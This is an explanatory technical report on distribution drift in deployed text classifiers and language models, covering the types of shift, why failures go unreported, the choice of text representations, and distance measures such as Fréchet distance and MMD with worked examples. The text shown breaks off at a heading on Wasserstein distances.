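# Distribution drift and temporal robustness in deployed language models and classifiers

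## What drift is and why a deployed model can fail without warning

Drift, often called distribution shift in the literature, is a change over time in the distribution of the data that a deployed machine-learning model receives. The distribution is what arrives and how often, including the topics people write about, the words they use, and the correct answers for what they write. Drift matters because a model usually stays the same after training, while the people who use it keep changing. A spam filter or a chatbot therefore processes text written later than the text it was trained on.

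Web text as a whole drifts steadily. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) sorted three large training collections for language models by year and found that the mix of words, grammatical categories and topics moved further from its 2013 state almost every year. Some of this drift comes from changes in how the text was collected rather than in what people wrote. The largest yearly change in topics came in 2017, when Common Crawl, the web archive behind all three collections, widened its coverage.

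### A classifier trained on last year's messages

A classifier is a model that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of classes. In *Addressing machine learning concept drift reveals declining vaccine sentiment*, Müller and Salathé (2020) studied how classifiers perform as their training data age. They collected 57.5 million English tweets about vaccination between July 2017 and October 2020, and annotators labelled a random sample of 11,893 as positive, neutral or negative towards vaccines. They trained each classifier on 1,600 labelled tweets covering 360 days, then tested it without further training on every later 90-day period.

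Over three years, the classifier's macro F1 score fell by more than 20% relative to its value at training time, with most of the fall within ten months. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. A class's F1 score combines the share of its tweets that the classifier finds with the share of tweets assigned to the class that belong there.

Müller and Salathé show the practical damage most clearly in a simulation of a public-health team that trains a model in August 2018 and keeps it for two years. The team's weekly index counts a positive tweet as 1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1. Models retrained every 90 days showed sentiment falling from mid-2019 and further during the pandemic. The simpler version of the old model showed flat sentiment, and by the end its index was 0.3 points higher than that of the retrained models. A version built on BERT, a stronger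 pretrained language model, made a smaller error of the same kind. The retrained models are an imperfect reference (Müller and Salathé call their BERT models mediocre), but flat sentiment is a believable finding about public opinion, so the team would have had no reason to suspect the classifier.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Write $x$ for an input, such as a message, and $y$ for its correct label. The joint distribution $P(x,y)$ gives the probability of meeting that message with that label, and it factors in two ways:

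$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

In the first product, $P(x)$ describes which messages arrive and $P(y \mid x)$ describes which label is correct for a given message. In the second, $P(y)$ gives the class proportions and $P(x \mid y)$ describes the messages within each class. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) built their definitions on these factors in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. One example is a classifier that separates customers' complaints from their other messages.

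- **Covariate shift:** $P(x)$ changes and $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. The company launches an app, and a third of the messages now concern it. What counts as a complaint is what it always was, but the classifier has seen few messages of this sort.
- **Label shift:** $P(y)$ changes and $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same. A faulty batch of goods triples the share of complaints, each of which reads much like complaints did before. The assumption suits problems in which the class produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms, which is the motivating case in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018).
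- **Concept drift:** $P(y \mid x)$ changes, so that the same message now deserves a different label. The company may decide that a request for a refund counts as a complaint. Language can do it too: *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (2026) gives "sick" and "fire" as words that can pass from negative to positive.

These definitions overlap. Suppose the word "refund" occurs in 20% of complaints and 5% of other messages. When complaints make up 10% of traffic, about 31% of the messages containing the word are complaints. When complaints grow to 40% of traffic, the figure rises to about 73%, even though people use the word as they did before. Label shift has changed the probability of a label given only part of the message. If the whole message fully determines its label, the probability of the label given the whole message is always 0 or 1, and label shift and covariate shift can then hold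 at once, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes. Concept drift in the narrow sense is a change in the right answer to the same input, so a change in proportions alone does not qualify.

Some authors use "concept drift" more broadly. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) applies the term to any change in the joint distribution, and Müller and Salathé use it about as broadly. Others call a change in the inputs "virtual drift" and a change in the correct answers "real drift". This report uses "concept drift" only in the narrow sense, because what a monitor can detect depends on which kind of change has occurred.

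Drift can also follow different patterns over time. In *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) distinguish abrupt drift, in which one distribution replaces another at a single moment, from gradual drift, in which data from both arrive together for a while. They call drift incremental if the distribution itself changes smoothly from one state to the next. Slang tends to spread in the gradual way, with some writers using "sick" as praise while others still mean it as a complaint. Old distributions can also return, as holiday messages do each December, making old training data useful again.

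The vaccine tweets drifted in more than one of these ways. In the autumn of 2019, every model's performance had recovered to its initial level, and some models had risen 5% above it. A team that audited its old classifier only then would have found nothing wrong, but performance dropped abruptly a few months later, in early 2020.

### When a shift costs accuracy

A shift in the inputs can lower a model's overall accuracy if it brings more of the inputs the model handles poorly. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of messages about topic A and 60% of messages about topic B. Its overall accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by traffic. If B makes up 10% of traffic, overall accuracy is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 87%. If B grows to 40%, overall accuracy falls nine points, to 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%, even though accuracy on each topic hasn't changed.

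If the model had been right on 87% of messages in both topics, the same growth of B would not have changed its overall accuracy, because the average of two equal accuracies stays the same however they are weighted. Comparing this month's messages with last month's would show the same change in either case, since the messages are the same.

Suppose instead that the traffic stays the same but the rule for topic A changes, so that one in ten messages on that topic should get the opposite label. If the classifier used to label all the affected messages correctly, its accuracy on A falls from 90% to 80%, and overall accuracy is again 78%.

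| Situation | Share of B | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Overall accuracy | Have the inputs changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 90% | 60% | 87% | – |
| B grows | 40% | 90% | 60% | 78% | Yes |
| B grows, model equally good on both | 40% | 87% | 87% | 87% | Yes |
| Rule for A changes | 10% | 80% | 60% | 78% | No |

If the rule linking inputs to correct answers changes but the inputs do not, no method that compares only inputs can detect the change, however sensitive it is. Tasche (2023) states more generally that two joint distributions of inputs and labels cannot be distinguished from inputs alone if they share the same input distribution. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) makes the same point about virtual drift, a change in the inputs, and real drift, a change in the answers. A detector without labels can detect virtual drift, with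 or without real drift, but cannot detect real drift that occurs alone.

People monitor inputs anyway, on the assumption that when the relationship between inputs and correct labels changes, the inputs usually change too. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) identifies this assumption as the basis of the unsupervised methods, while *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (2024) warns that one kind of change can occur without the other, and that their severity doesn't always match. The assumption seems reasonable for changes in language, because a word that becomes praise will probably start to appear next to different words. It seems much weaker when the classifier's owner rewrites the labelling policy, because customers don't start writing differently on the day a company redefines a complaint.

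### Why nothing reports the failure

Ordinary software often stops or raises an error when it receives something it cannot handle, but machine-learning systems "tend to fail silently" (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018, *Failing Loudly*). A classifier computes a score for each of its classes and returns the class with the highest score for any text, including text unlike anything in its training data. Its answer to a message it has no basis for judging therefore has the same form as every other answer.

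The usual test before launch, which scores a model on a random held-out part of the training-period data, does not give warning either. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained models on data up to a given period, then compared their scores on held-out data from that period with their scores on data from later periods. On the task of sorting scientific papers by subject, most text models lost about three points of AUC, a measure of how reliably a model ranks a paper that belongs to a category above one that does not. Models built on the pretrained encoders DeBERTa-v3 and ELECTRA lost 6.5 and 7.3 points, respectively. Yet DeBERTa-v3 was the steadiest model on the task of predicting the star ratings of Amazon reviews. On that task, the recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, had the lowest error at first and the largest increase later. A developer could not have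 predicted these results from a good held-out score or from a model's steadiness on another task.

Regularly checking a model's answers against correct labels would expose these failures, but in most deployments the labels are slow, partial or missing. Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams*, call the wait between an input and its label the verification latency, which is infinite if the label never comes. They point out that nobody can confidently verify a model's accuracy in use if the only labels date from before launch. Most systems receive data too quickly for people to label all of it. In the two-topic example, if labels take six weeks to arrive, the model runs at 78% accuracy for six weeks while the latest verified figure is still 87%.

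A model's predictions sometimes determine which labels are ever observed. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, give the example of a lender that learns whether applicants repay only if it accepts them. Similarly, when a filter deletes the messages it flags, nobody checks whether they should have been deleted. Accuracy measured on the remaining cases can then be biased, and waiting longer does not remove the bias.

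Even prompt and complete labels can mislead when a team reduces them to one number. With two classes, positive and negative, accuracy is

$$P(y{=}1)\times\text{recall} + P(y{=}0)\times\text{specificity}$$

where recall is the share of positive cases that the model gets right and specificity is the share of negative cases that it gets right. The arithmetic is that of the two topics, with classes in their place. Under pure label shift the messages within each class do not change, so a fixed model keeps its recall and its specificity, and accuracy still moves whenever the two differ. Prati and de Faria therefore track recall and specificity separately, in order to tell a change of proportions from a real loss of skill. Their method has to cope with rare classes, which may not occur at all in a short window and then leave recall undefined, as zero divided by zero.

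An average score can also hide a failure in one class. Among the vaccine tweets, performance dropped mainly on the negative ones, which made up 18% of the labels and were presumably the ones a health agency most needed to see. Müller and Salathé suggested that anti-vaccine talk may change faster, or that the classifier may have learned the smallest class less well. They compared the tweets' content across periods and concluded that anti-vaccine content drifts faster than pro-vaccine content, which supports the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

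### Four things that can change

Without timely labels, a team can only compare the inputs. Because it cannot compare raw text directly, it uses an encoder, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers called a representation, or embedding. Texts with similar content tend to get similar lists. Müller and Salathé used a BERT model to turn each tweet into 1,024 numbers, averaged the tweets of each period, and measured how closely the averages pointed in the same direction. The two periods furthest apart in time were the least alike. Periods between February 2019 and February 2020 resembled one another, and the classifiers also lost little performance in 2019. This match is encouraging for detecting performance loss from inputs alone, but it was judged by eye on one dataset with about ten overlapping periods.

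Once an encoder is involved, four things can change: the inputs, the correct answers, the deployed model and the encoder. A change in the inputs alters the embeddings, whether or not accuracy suffers. If only the correct answers change, accuracy changes but the embeddings stay the same. A provider may also update the deployed model without announcing it, which changes its answers even though users write as before. Replacing the encoder doesn't affect those answers, but it gives the same message a different embedding, so a comparison with last year's stored embeddings will show a large shift even if the traffic hasn't changed.

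The deployed model and the encoder each have a training cutoff, the date after which their training data contain little or no text. For most models, the cutoff depends on when the developers gathered the text, but some researchers set it deliberately. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents language models trained from scratch on Polish from before 1918. It also describes an earlier series, TiMaGPT, whose twelve English models have cutoffs between 2011 and 2022 so that a model used to test forecasts cannot have read about the outcome.

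Language models predict text less well the further it is in time from their training data. Thomas and colleagues trained a separate small language model on each year of web text and tested it on the other years. They took its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, and subtracted the loss of the model trained on the test year, so that years with harder text would not distort the comparison. The excess loss was smallest between neighbouring years and grew with the gap. It grew faster when the test text came after the training text, as it does in deployment, than when it came before.

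Performance on a particular task can still either fall or rise on data from later years. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that Thomas and colleagues tested did worse on later years when predicting citations between scientific papers, but better when answering questions about the news.

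## Choosing a representation of the text to compare

Comparing two months of messages requires a numerical representation of each message. Raw text doesn't work because two long messages are almost never identical, so the exact wording would differ from month to month even in stable traffic. Strings of characters also have no natural distance that would put "I want a refund" close to "please return my money". The usual representations are word counts, a vector from a general-purpose encoder, the deployed model's own hidden states, and its output probabilities. Each discards part of the message, and no statistical test can detect a change in the discarded part.

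### Word counts

The simplest representation of a message is a vector of word counts, with one position for each word in a fixed vocabulary. A common refinement, TF-IDF, gives less weight to words that appear in most messages, such as "the". These vectors are easy to interpret because a team can look up which words became more frequent. But they lose word order, so "the app is good, the shop is not" and "the shop is good, the app is not" get the same vector. Also, if the team built its vocabulary from the reference sample, the name of a product launched later has no position in the vector.

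Chang, Halder and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift*, separate changes in vocabulary from changes in grammar and meaning. For a text with $n$ content words (mainly nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs), they measure vocabulary drift by the cross-entropy

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P_{\text{train}}(w_i)$$

where $P_{\text{train}}(w_i)$ is the frequency of the word $w_i$ among the content words of the training data. Words that were rare in training raise the score. By this measure "The beagle was ecstatic" is far from "The dog was happy", although the two mean nearly the same.

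To measure structural drift, Chang and colleagues replace each word with its part of speech and check how well the training data's grammatical patterns predict the resulting sequence. They also measure semantic drift, which covers changes in a word's meaning, as with "sick". Word counts miss such a change unless the neighbouring words change too, so they compare the vectors that a language model computes for the word in the old and new texts.

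### From tokens to one vector

A general-purpose encoder takes word order and context into account. Seldon's *Text drift detection on IMDB movie reviews*, a tutorial for the company's monitoring library, shows the steps using BERT. A tokenizer first splits each review into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and cuts or pads the sequence to 100 tokens. Any change that occurs only near the end of long reviews is therefore lost before encoding.

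BERT then passes the tokens through a series of layers. Each layer computes a hidden state for every token, a vector of 768 numbers that depends on the token and those around it. The tutorial averages the hidden states from the last eight layers into a single vector of 768 numbers for the whole review, a step called pooling. One could instead use only the vector of a special token that BERT places at the start of every text. BERT's ready-made output for that token comes from training to predict whether one sentence follows another, and Seldon warns that it is usually a poor summary of the content.

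Averaging weakens local changes. If one token in a hundred changes and the others keep their hidden states, the average moves by only a hundredth of that token's change. Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026) avoid this in *ASK-NN*, where they look for invented claims in a model's answers by treating each token's hidden state as a separate data point and comparing the prompt's tokens with the response's. But standard tests assume independent data points, and neighbouring tokens depend strongly on one another.

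Many systems then normalise the vector, dividing it by its length so that only its direction matters. Some also reduce the number of dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps only the few directions in which the reference messages differ most, which can discard the direction in which new messages differ. If all the reference messages are in English, language accounts for almost none of their variation, so PCA may drop the direction that would have separated Spanish messages from English ones. The tutorial instead reduces its 768 numbers to 32 with an untrained autoencoder, a network with random weights, which does not favour the reference sample's main directions.

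The largest loss may come from the encoder's training. Seldon points out that comparing embeddings is not strictly the same as comparing inputs, because the encoder's training data and objective affect which differences appear in the vectors. Suppose an encoder has learned to give paraphrases nearly the same vector. If customers start using chatbots to write their complaints, the style may change completely while the embeddings hardly change.

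A team can test for this by rewriting some of its own messages and measuring how far each embedding moves. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) applies this idea to 16 embedding models, using language models to rewrite texts and measuring the movement as one minus the cosine similarity of the old and new vectors. Because the benchmark is about robustness, it favours models whose embeddings move little when the wording changes and the meaning doesn't. Someone monitoring for changes in style would want a model whose embeddings move more in that case.

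### The deployed model's hidden states

A deployed neural network already computes hidden states for every message, so a monitor can use those instead of running a separate encoder. *Sequential drift detection in deep learning classifiers* (Ackerman, Dube and Farchi, 2020) does this for image classifiers, using the layer just before the output. It averages that layer's vectors over a batch of 16 images and measures how far the average lies from that of the training images. This gives one number per batch, which is easy to track over time. However, the average stays the same if some images' vectors move one way and others move equally far the other way.

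DriftLens, the method in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection from Deep Learning Representations in Real-time* (2024), compares whole distributions of hidden states, both for the full batch and for each predicted class. Its code lets the user set the number of principal components for the whole batch and for each class. A per-class comparison can reveal a change in a small class, such as the negative vaccine tweets, that a comparison of the whole batch would miss. The developers report better detection than earlier methods in 11 of 13 cases across text, images and speech.

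Hidden states from a late layer mostly keep the information the model uses for its task, which makes them good for identifying individual inputs the model is likely to get wrong. Chang and colleagues found this with Amazon reviews from 2001 to 2015. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to classify reviews from one year as positive or negative, then tested it on later years. They used each new review's average distance from the training reviews to predict whether the model would classify it correctly. These predictions reached an AUC of 0.83 with embeddings from the fine-tuned model, but only 0.56 with embeddings from before fine-tuning (0.5 is chance).

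The fine-tuned embeddings did much worse at predicting the model's overall accuracy. Their error was 2.4 times that of assuming accuracy had not changed, while a combination of the vocabulary, structural and semantic measures cut that baseline error by 15%. The baseline was hard to beat here because accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average between the training year and later years. Still, these distances seem better suited to picking out suspicious messages than to estimating how much performance has dropped.

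### Output probabilities

The most compressed representation of the text is the model's final output. For the message about the app, a complaint classifier might return probabilities of 0.93 for "complaint" and 0.07 for "other". This output leaves out everything else about the message, including its mention of an app.

*Black-box shift detection* compares a classifier's outputs before and after deployment. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* introduced the method with the example of a clinic's model that predicts pneumonia from X-rays. When the clinic trained the model in August, 0.1% of patients had pneumonia, but in January the model predicted pneumonia for 5%. The method infers a change in the true rate of pneumonia from these predictions by assuming label shift, which means that X-rays of patients with pneumonia look the same as before, as do X-rays of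 patients without it.

Write $p$ for probabilities in the training period, $q$ for current ones, and $\hat{y}$ for the predicted class. Under label shift, a fixed classifier keeps its rates of prediction within each class, $p(\hat{y} \mid y)$, so the current share of each prediction is

$$q(\hat{y}) = \sum_y p(\hat{y} \mid y)\,q(y)$$

Suppose the complaint classifier flags 80% of complaints and 10% of other messages. When complaints make up 10% of traffic, it flags 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10% = 17% of all messages. When they make up 40%, it flags 38%. The team can also calculate the share of complaints from the 38%, since (38 − 10) / (80 − 10) = 0.4.

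The classifier may be biased or inaccurate, as long as its predictions distinguish the classes. Formally, its confusion matrix, the table of how often each true class receives each prediction, must be invertible. With two classes, the classifier must flag complaints and other messages at different rates. If it flagged 80% of both, it would flag 80% of all messages whatever the share of complaints. The training data must also include every class that now occurs. Under these conditions, the distribution of predictions changes if and only if the class proportions change.

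Without the label-shift assumption, only part of this result holds. A change in the distribution of predictions still proves that the inputs have changed, because a fixed model gives the same outputs for the same inputs. But the inputs can also change while the distribution of predictions stays the same. For example, if messages about the app replace messages about late deliveries, and the classifier flags both at the same rate, a test on its predicted classes will detect no shift.

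### Which representation detects most

Rabanser and colleagues made the first major comparison of these choices, using images. They worked with MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), which each have ten classes. They simulated shifts by adding noise, rotating and shifting images, removing part of one class, and making adversarial changes designed to fool the classifier. They tried several representations with several tests on 10 to 10,000 images from the shifted data, and averaged the results over five random splits.

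The table gives the share of shifts detected when the tests allowed a false alarm rate of 5%. For most representations, the test compared each number in the representation separately and corrected for making multiple comparisons. A domain classifier instead learns to tell reference images from current ones, and signals a shift if it does better than chance on images it hasn't seen.

| Representation | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
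|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Principal components | 11% | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Untrained autoencoder | 12% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Trained autoencoder | 18% | 38% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifier's probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Classifier's top class only | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The label classifier's probabilities worked best at every sample size in the table, even though many of the shifts broke the label-shift assumption. One likely reason is that ten probabilities require a correction for only ten comparisons, while a colour image in CIFAR-10 has 3,072 pixel values. But this can't be the whole explanation, because PCA reduced each image to 32 numbers and did worse than raw pixels on 10,000 images. The classifier's confidence also mattered. When Rabanser and colleagues kept only its top class, detection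 fell from 79% to 57% at the largest sample size.

The best representation also depended on the test. With a test that compared all the numbers jointly, the untrained autoencoder came first, with 61% at 1,000 images, the largest sample used for that test. The classifier's probabilities reached 50% at the same size.

Using the classifier's probabilities, the separate tests detected 54% of large shifts with 20 images but needed 10,000 to detect the same share of small ones. When part of one class was missing, they detected the shift 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% of the time with 10,000. A team that checks small daily samples could easily miss changes of this size.

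Rabanser and colleagues left text to future work, and their ranking may not hold for text. Noise and rotation make an image harder to recognise, so they are likely to affect a classifier's confidence directly, but a new topic in customer messages might not.

### Comparing encoders on text

*Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) compared six text representations. Four of its five authors had a commercial interest in the results because they worked at Fiddler AI, which sells a monitoring platform that includes the method they tested.

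Their method counts how many messages fall in each region of the embedding space. They define the regions with k-means, an algorithm that groups the reference embeddings into a chosen number of clusters, each with a centre. Dividing every dimension into intervals would create far too many regions, since even two intervals in each of 300 dimensions give $2^{300}$. They assign every new message to the nearest centre and calculate the share of messages in each cluster. The drift value is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these shares and the reference shares. It does not change when messages move only within a cluster.

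They measured drift sensitivity by varying the mix of topics in newsgroup posts and the mix of demographic groups mentioned in online comments, and recording how much the drift value changed. They also compared Amazon food reviews from 2006 and 2007 with later ones. Every representation had 300 dimensions and every comparison used 10 clusters.

The Universal Sentence Encoder and two OpenAI embedding models, Ada-001 and Ada-002, responded well to drift on all three datasets, but none was consistently the best. Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, did poorly on all three. TF-IDF and BERT did well on some datasets and badly on others. Adding clusters raised sensitivity only up to about 6 to 10 clusters. Adding dimensions helped only up to about 256, so the larger models' advantage doesn't seem to come from their longer vectors.

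These results measure how strongly the drift value responds to a shift, but detection is reliable only if the value also stays low when nothing has changed. Gupta and colleagues did not report how many shifts each encoder would detect at a fixed false alarm rate.

Their deployment example gives some practical support. They monitored 1.3 million search queries on a design platform over two and a half months, with 500,000 earlier queries as the reference. The drift value rose in the fifth week and stayed high, mostly because of one cluster that contained gibberish and non-English queries. A change in how the company's own systems processed such queries had caused the drift.

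More recent work compares encoders for related purposes. *Text-ADBench* (2025) tests the detection of individual unusual texts and combines encoders and pooling methods into 33 representations for each dataset. Thomas and colleagues tracked web text with two encoders from the Qwen family and compared the drift with the distances between whole collections to make it easier to interpret. In 2013, drift within one collection grew to about the distance between two of the collections, DCLM and Nemotron. With both encoders, the average embedding moved much more than the spacing between neighbouring documents changed, so a simple comparison of averages can detect a good deal of this kind of drift.

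### Keeping the encoder fixed

Whichever encoder a team chooses, it must use the same version for the reference and current samples. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), which studies safety classifiers built on embeddings, notes that an encoder update might, for example, rotate all the vectors. A rotation preserves the distances between messages encoded by the same version. A new version can therefore be as good as the old one even though their vectors are incompatible.

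The team also has to keep every other step between the text and the final numbers unchanged, including the tokenizer, length limit, layer, pooling, and any principal components or cluster centres. When it upgrades the encoder, it should encode the reference messages again, so it needs to have kept their text. If the monitor uses the deployed model's own hidden states or outputs, the team needs a new reference every time it retrains that model.

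An encoder that runs on a provider's servers is harder to keep fixed, but the team can detect changes by encoding the same few messages every day and checking that their vectors stay the same, apart from tiny numerical differences. Even a fixed encoder may capture little of the meaning of words coined after its training cutoff.

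## Distances between two samples of representations

The same encoder maps each message to a vector, so each sample is a cloud of points. The reference vectors are $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and the current vectors are $y_1,\dots,y_n$, all with $d$ dimensions. Monitoring requires a single number for how far apart the two clouds are. The common measures can give completely different results because each compares different features of the clouds.

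Suppose the encoder returns one number per message. In the reference period, it is −1 or 1 with equal probability. In the current period, it is −2, 0 or 2, with probabilities 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8. The two periods have no value in common, so a monitor ought to detect the change. But both periods have mean 0 and variance 1. The variance in the current period is (1/8) × 4 + (3/4) × 0 + (1/8) × 4 = 1.

### Distance between centroids

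The centroid of a sample is the average of its vectors. The simplest measure is the length of the difference between the two centroids:

$$D_{\text{centroid}} = \lVert \bar{x} - \bar{y} \rVert$$

Many monitors instead use the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the centroids and ignores their lengths. Both distances need only one pass through the data. The centroid distance is 0 whenever movements in opposite directions cancel out, as in the three-point example.

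The plain distance also counts a shift equally in every direction, although embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. Hotelling's $T^2$ corrects for this with the covariance matrix $S$, which records how much each dimension varies and how each pair of dimensions varies together. Up to a factor that depends on the sample sizes,

$$T^2 = (\bar{x} - \bar{y})^\top S^{-1} (\bar{x} - \bar{y})$$

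A shift therefore counts more in a direction where messages normally vary little. The distance still depends on the difference between the centroids, so it is also 0 in the example.

The correction can matter a great deal. Liu, Gerdes and Deltorn (2026), in *Beyond frequency measures*, looked for scientific terms whose meaning had changed by comparing each term's embeddings in astrophysics abstracts from 2010 and 2024. Experts had marked 15 of the 20 terms with the highest $T^2$ as changed, but only two of the 20 with the highest cosine distance. However, $T^2$ also tended to be high for terms that had become more popular, and over the full list it correlated only weakly with the experts' judgements (0.13). Those judgements were also uncertain. A second expert who relabelled some of the terms from a parallel study of language-processing papers agreed with the first on 58% of them.

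A monitor can keep opposite movements from cancelling by measuring each message's distance from a centroid before averaging. In *Task-Sensitive Concept Drift Detector with Constraint Embedding*, Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer (2021) train a classifier so that each class gathers tightly around its own centroid, then track how far new inputs lie from the nearest centroid. With a single centroid at 0, the average distance in the three-point example falls from 1 to 0.5. One of their two detectors would still miss this change because it responds only to rising distances. Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer tested the method on numerical tabular data with artificial drift, not on text.

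Even when a shift moves the vectors, the measured distance can misrepresent the size of the shift. In simulations reported in *Balancing Efficiency and Sensitivity in Embedding-Based Concept Drift Detection for Deep Learning*, Bruin (2025) found that vector-based measures responded quickly to small shifts but saturated early. This makes them more useful for detecting a shift than for measuring its size.

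### Fréchet distance and per-class monitoring

The Fréchet distance compares the spread of the clouds as well as their centres. For each sample, the monitor computes the centroid and the covariance matrix, $S_x$ or $S_y$, and combines them as follows:

$$D_F^2 = \lVert \bar{x} - \bar{y} \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\left(S_x + S_y - 2\left(S_x^{1/2} S_y S_x^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In one dimension the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Two samples with the same mean and standard deviations of 1 and 3 are therefore 2 apart.

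In the three-point example both terms are 0, so the Fréchet distance is 0. It is 0 for any two clouds with the same mean and covariance, even if their shapes differ. Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, gives the example of points on the surface of a sphere and points spread throughout a ball, scaled so that their covariances match.

DriftLens, the monitor for deployed classifiers described in the previous section, uses this distance. Its code calls it the Fréchet Inception Distance, a name from image generation, where researchers usually compute it on the features of a network called Inception. Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues divide the work into two phases:

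1. Before monitoring starts, they run historical data through the classifier and collect the embeddings and predicted labels. They reduce the dimensions with PCA, then compute a mean and covariance for the whole dataset and for each predicted class. They also estimate how large the distances can get without drift.
2. During monitoring, they divide the traffic into windows of fixed size and repeat the calculation for each window. This gives one Fréchet distance for the whole window and one for each class.

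PCA reduces the number of samples needed to estimate a covariance matrix. In 768 dimensions, a full-rank estimate needs at least 768 linearly independent vectors per window, and per-class monitoring needs that many in every class. If a complaint classifier flags 17% of messages, the team must wait for about 4,500 messages to get 768 flagged ones. Using fewer dimensions allows shorter windows but risks dropping the direction in which the traffic is drifting.

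Per-class distances can reveal a change that cancels out over the whole window. Suppose a classifier in the three-point example puts negative numbers in one class and all others in a second. In the negative class, the value moves from −1 to −2, a Fréchet distance of 1. The second class used to contain only the value 1 and now contains 0 with probability 6/7 and 2 with probability 1/7, so its mean is 2/7 and its variance is 24/49. Its squared Fréchet distance is (1 − 2/7)² + 24/49 = 25/49 + 24/49 = 1. The distance is therefore 1 for each class, although it is 0 for the whole window.

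Greco and colleagues model each group of embeddings as a multivariate normal distribution, a bell-shaped distribution defined by its mean and covariance. This assumption seems more plausible for a single class than for all classes together, since they form separate clumps. But the groups depend on the classifier's predictions, so a misclassified message counts towards the wrong group.

An updated evaluation reports that the method detected drift better than earlier methods in 15 of 17 cases. It also reports a correlation of at least 0.85 between the distance and the severity of the drift, and a running time of no more than 0.2 seconds.

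### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares how similar messages are within each sample with how similar they are across the two. If nothing has changed, a reference message should resemble a current message as much as it resembles another reference message. The usual measure of similarity is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

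which is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. The monitor averages the kernel over all pairs within the reference sample ($\bar{k}_{xx}$), all pairs within the current sample ($\bar{k}_{yy}$), and all pairs across them ($\bar{k}_{xy}$), then combines the three averages:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \bar{k}_{xx} + \bar{k}_{yy} - 2\,\bar{k}_{xy}$$

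This calculation also pairs each message with itself, which makes the result slightly too high in finite samples. An unbiased version leaves those pairs out.

In the three-point example with $\sigma = 1$, two independent reference values are equal half the time and 2 apart half the time, so their average similarity is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × $e^{-2}$ = 0.5677. The same calculation gives 0.6445 for two current values and 0.5321 for one value from each period. The squared MMD is 0.5677 + 0.6445 − 2 × 0.5321 = 0.148, so MMD detects the change that the centroid and Fréchet distances miss.

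MMD is itself a distance between centroids, measured after a kernel implicitly maps each vector into a much larger space (Wan, Liang and Yoon, 2024, *Online Drift Detection with Maximum Concept Discrepancy*). With a Gaussian kernel, the centroids in that space coincide only if the distributions are identical, so MMD can in principle detect any difference between them. But with a poorly chosen bandwidth, the distance can be too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

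The usual choice, the median rule, sets $\sigma$ to the median distance between pairs of points in the combined sample. In the three-point example, this gives the value of 1 used above. Doubling $\sigma$ to 2 would cut the squared MMD from 0.148 to 0.003, and raising $\sigma$ to 4 would cut it to 0.00002. When $\sigma$ is large, nearly all pairs have a similarity near 1, and the MMD reflects little beyond differences in mean and variance. When $\sigma$ is much too small, almost every pair has a similarity near 0, and the result depends mostly on the few pairs that happen to be nearly identical.

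The median rule works well here because the change is about as large as the spread of the points, but it can fail badly when the change is on a finer scale. Kaleche took windows of 200 text embeddings, made them less diverse, then stretched them to restore their original mean and covariance exactly. MMD separated altered from unaltered windows with an AUC of 0.60 at the median bandwidth and 1.00 at a quarter of that bandwidth.

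Kaleche argues that the bandwidth should match the size of the region that changes. In a further experiment, Kaleche replaced a few per cent of each window with a tight cluster of known radius. The best bandwidth was typically 1.12 times the cluster's radius, but individual estimates ranged from 0.65 to 4.07 times. The highest estimates arose because some runs had a second peak at a bandwidth as wide as the whole cloud. A team doesn't know the size of the next change, so it is safer to compute MMD at several bandwidths. These results come from artificial changes in one independent researcher's preprint, but the bandwidth problem follows from the MMD formula.

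Wan and colleagues replace the fixed kernel with a neural network. They keep training it to give similar outputs for samples from the same short period, and different outputs for samples that are far apart in time or contain added noise. They measure drift as the distance between the network's average outputs for two neighbouring periods. They report better detection than existing methods across 11 datasets. However, the network changes as it trains, so drift values from March and June are not on the same scale.

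### Wasserstein distances

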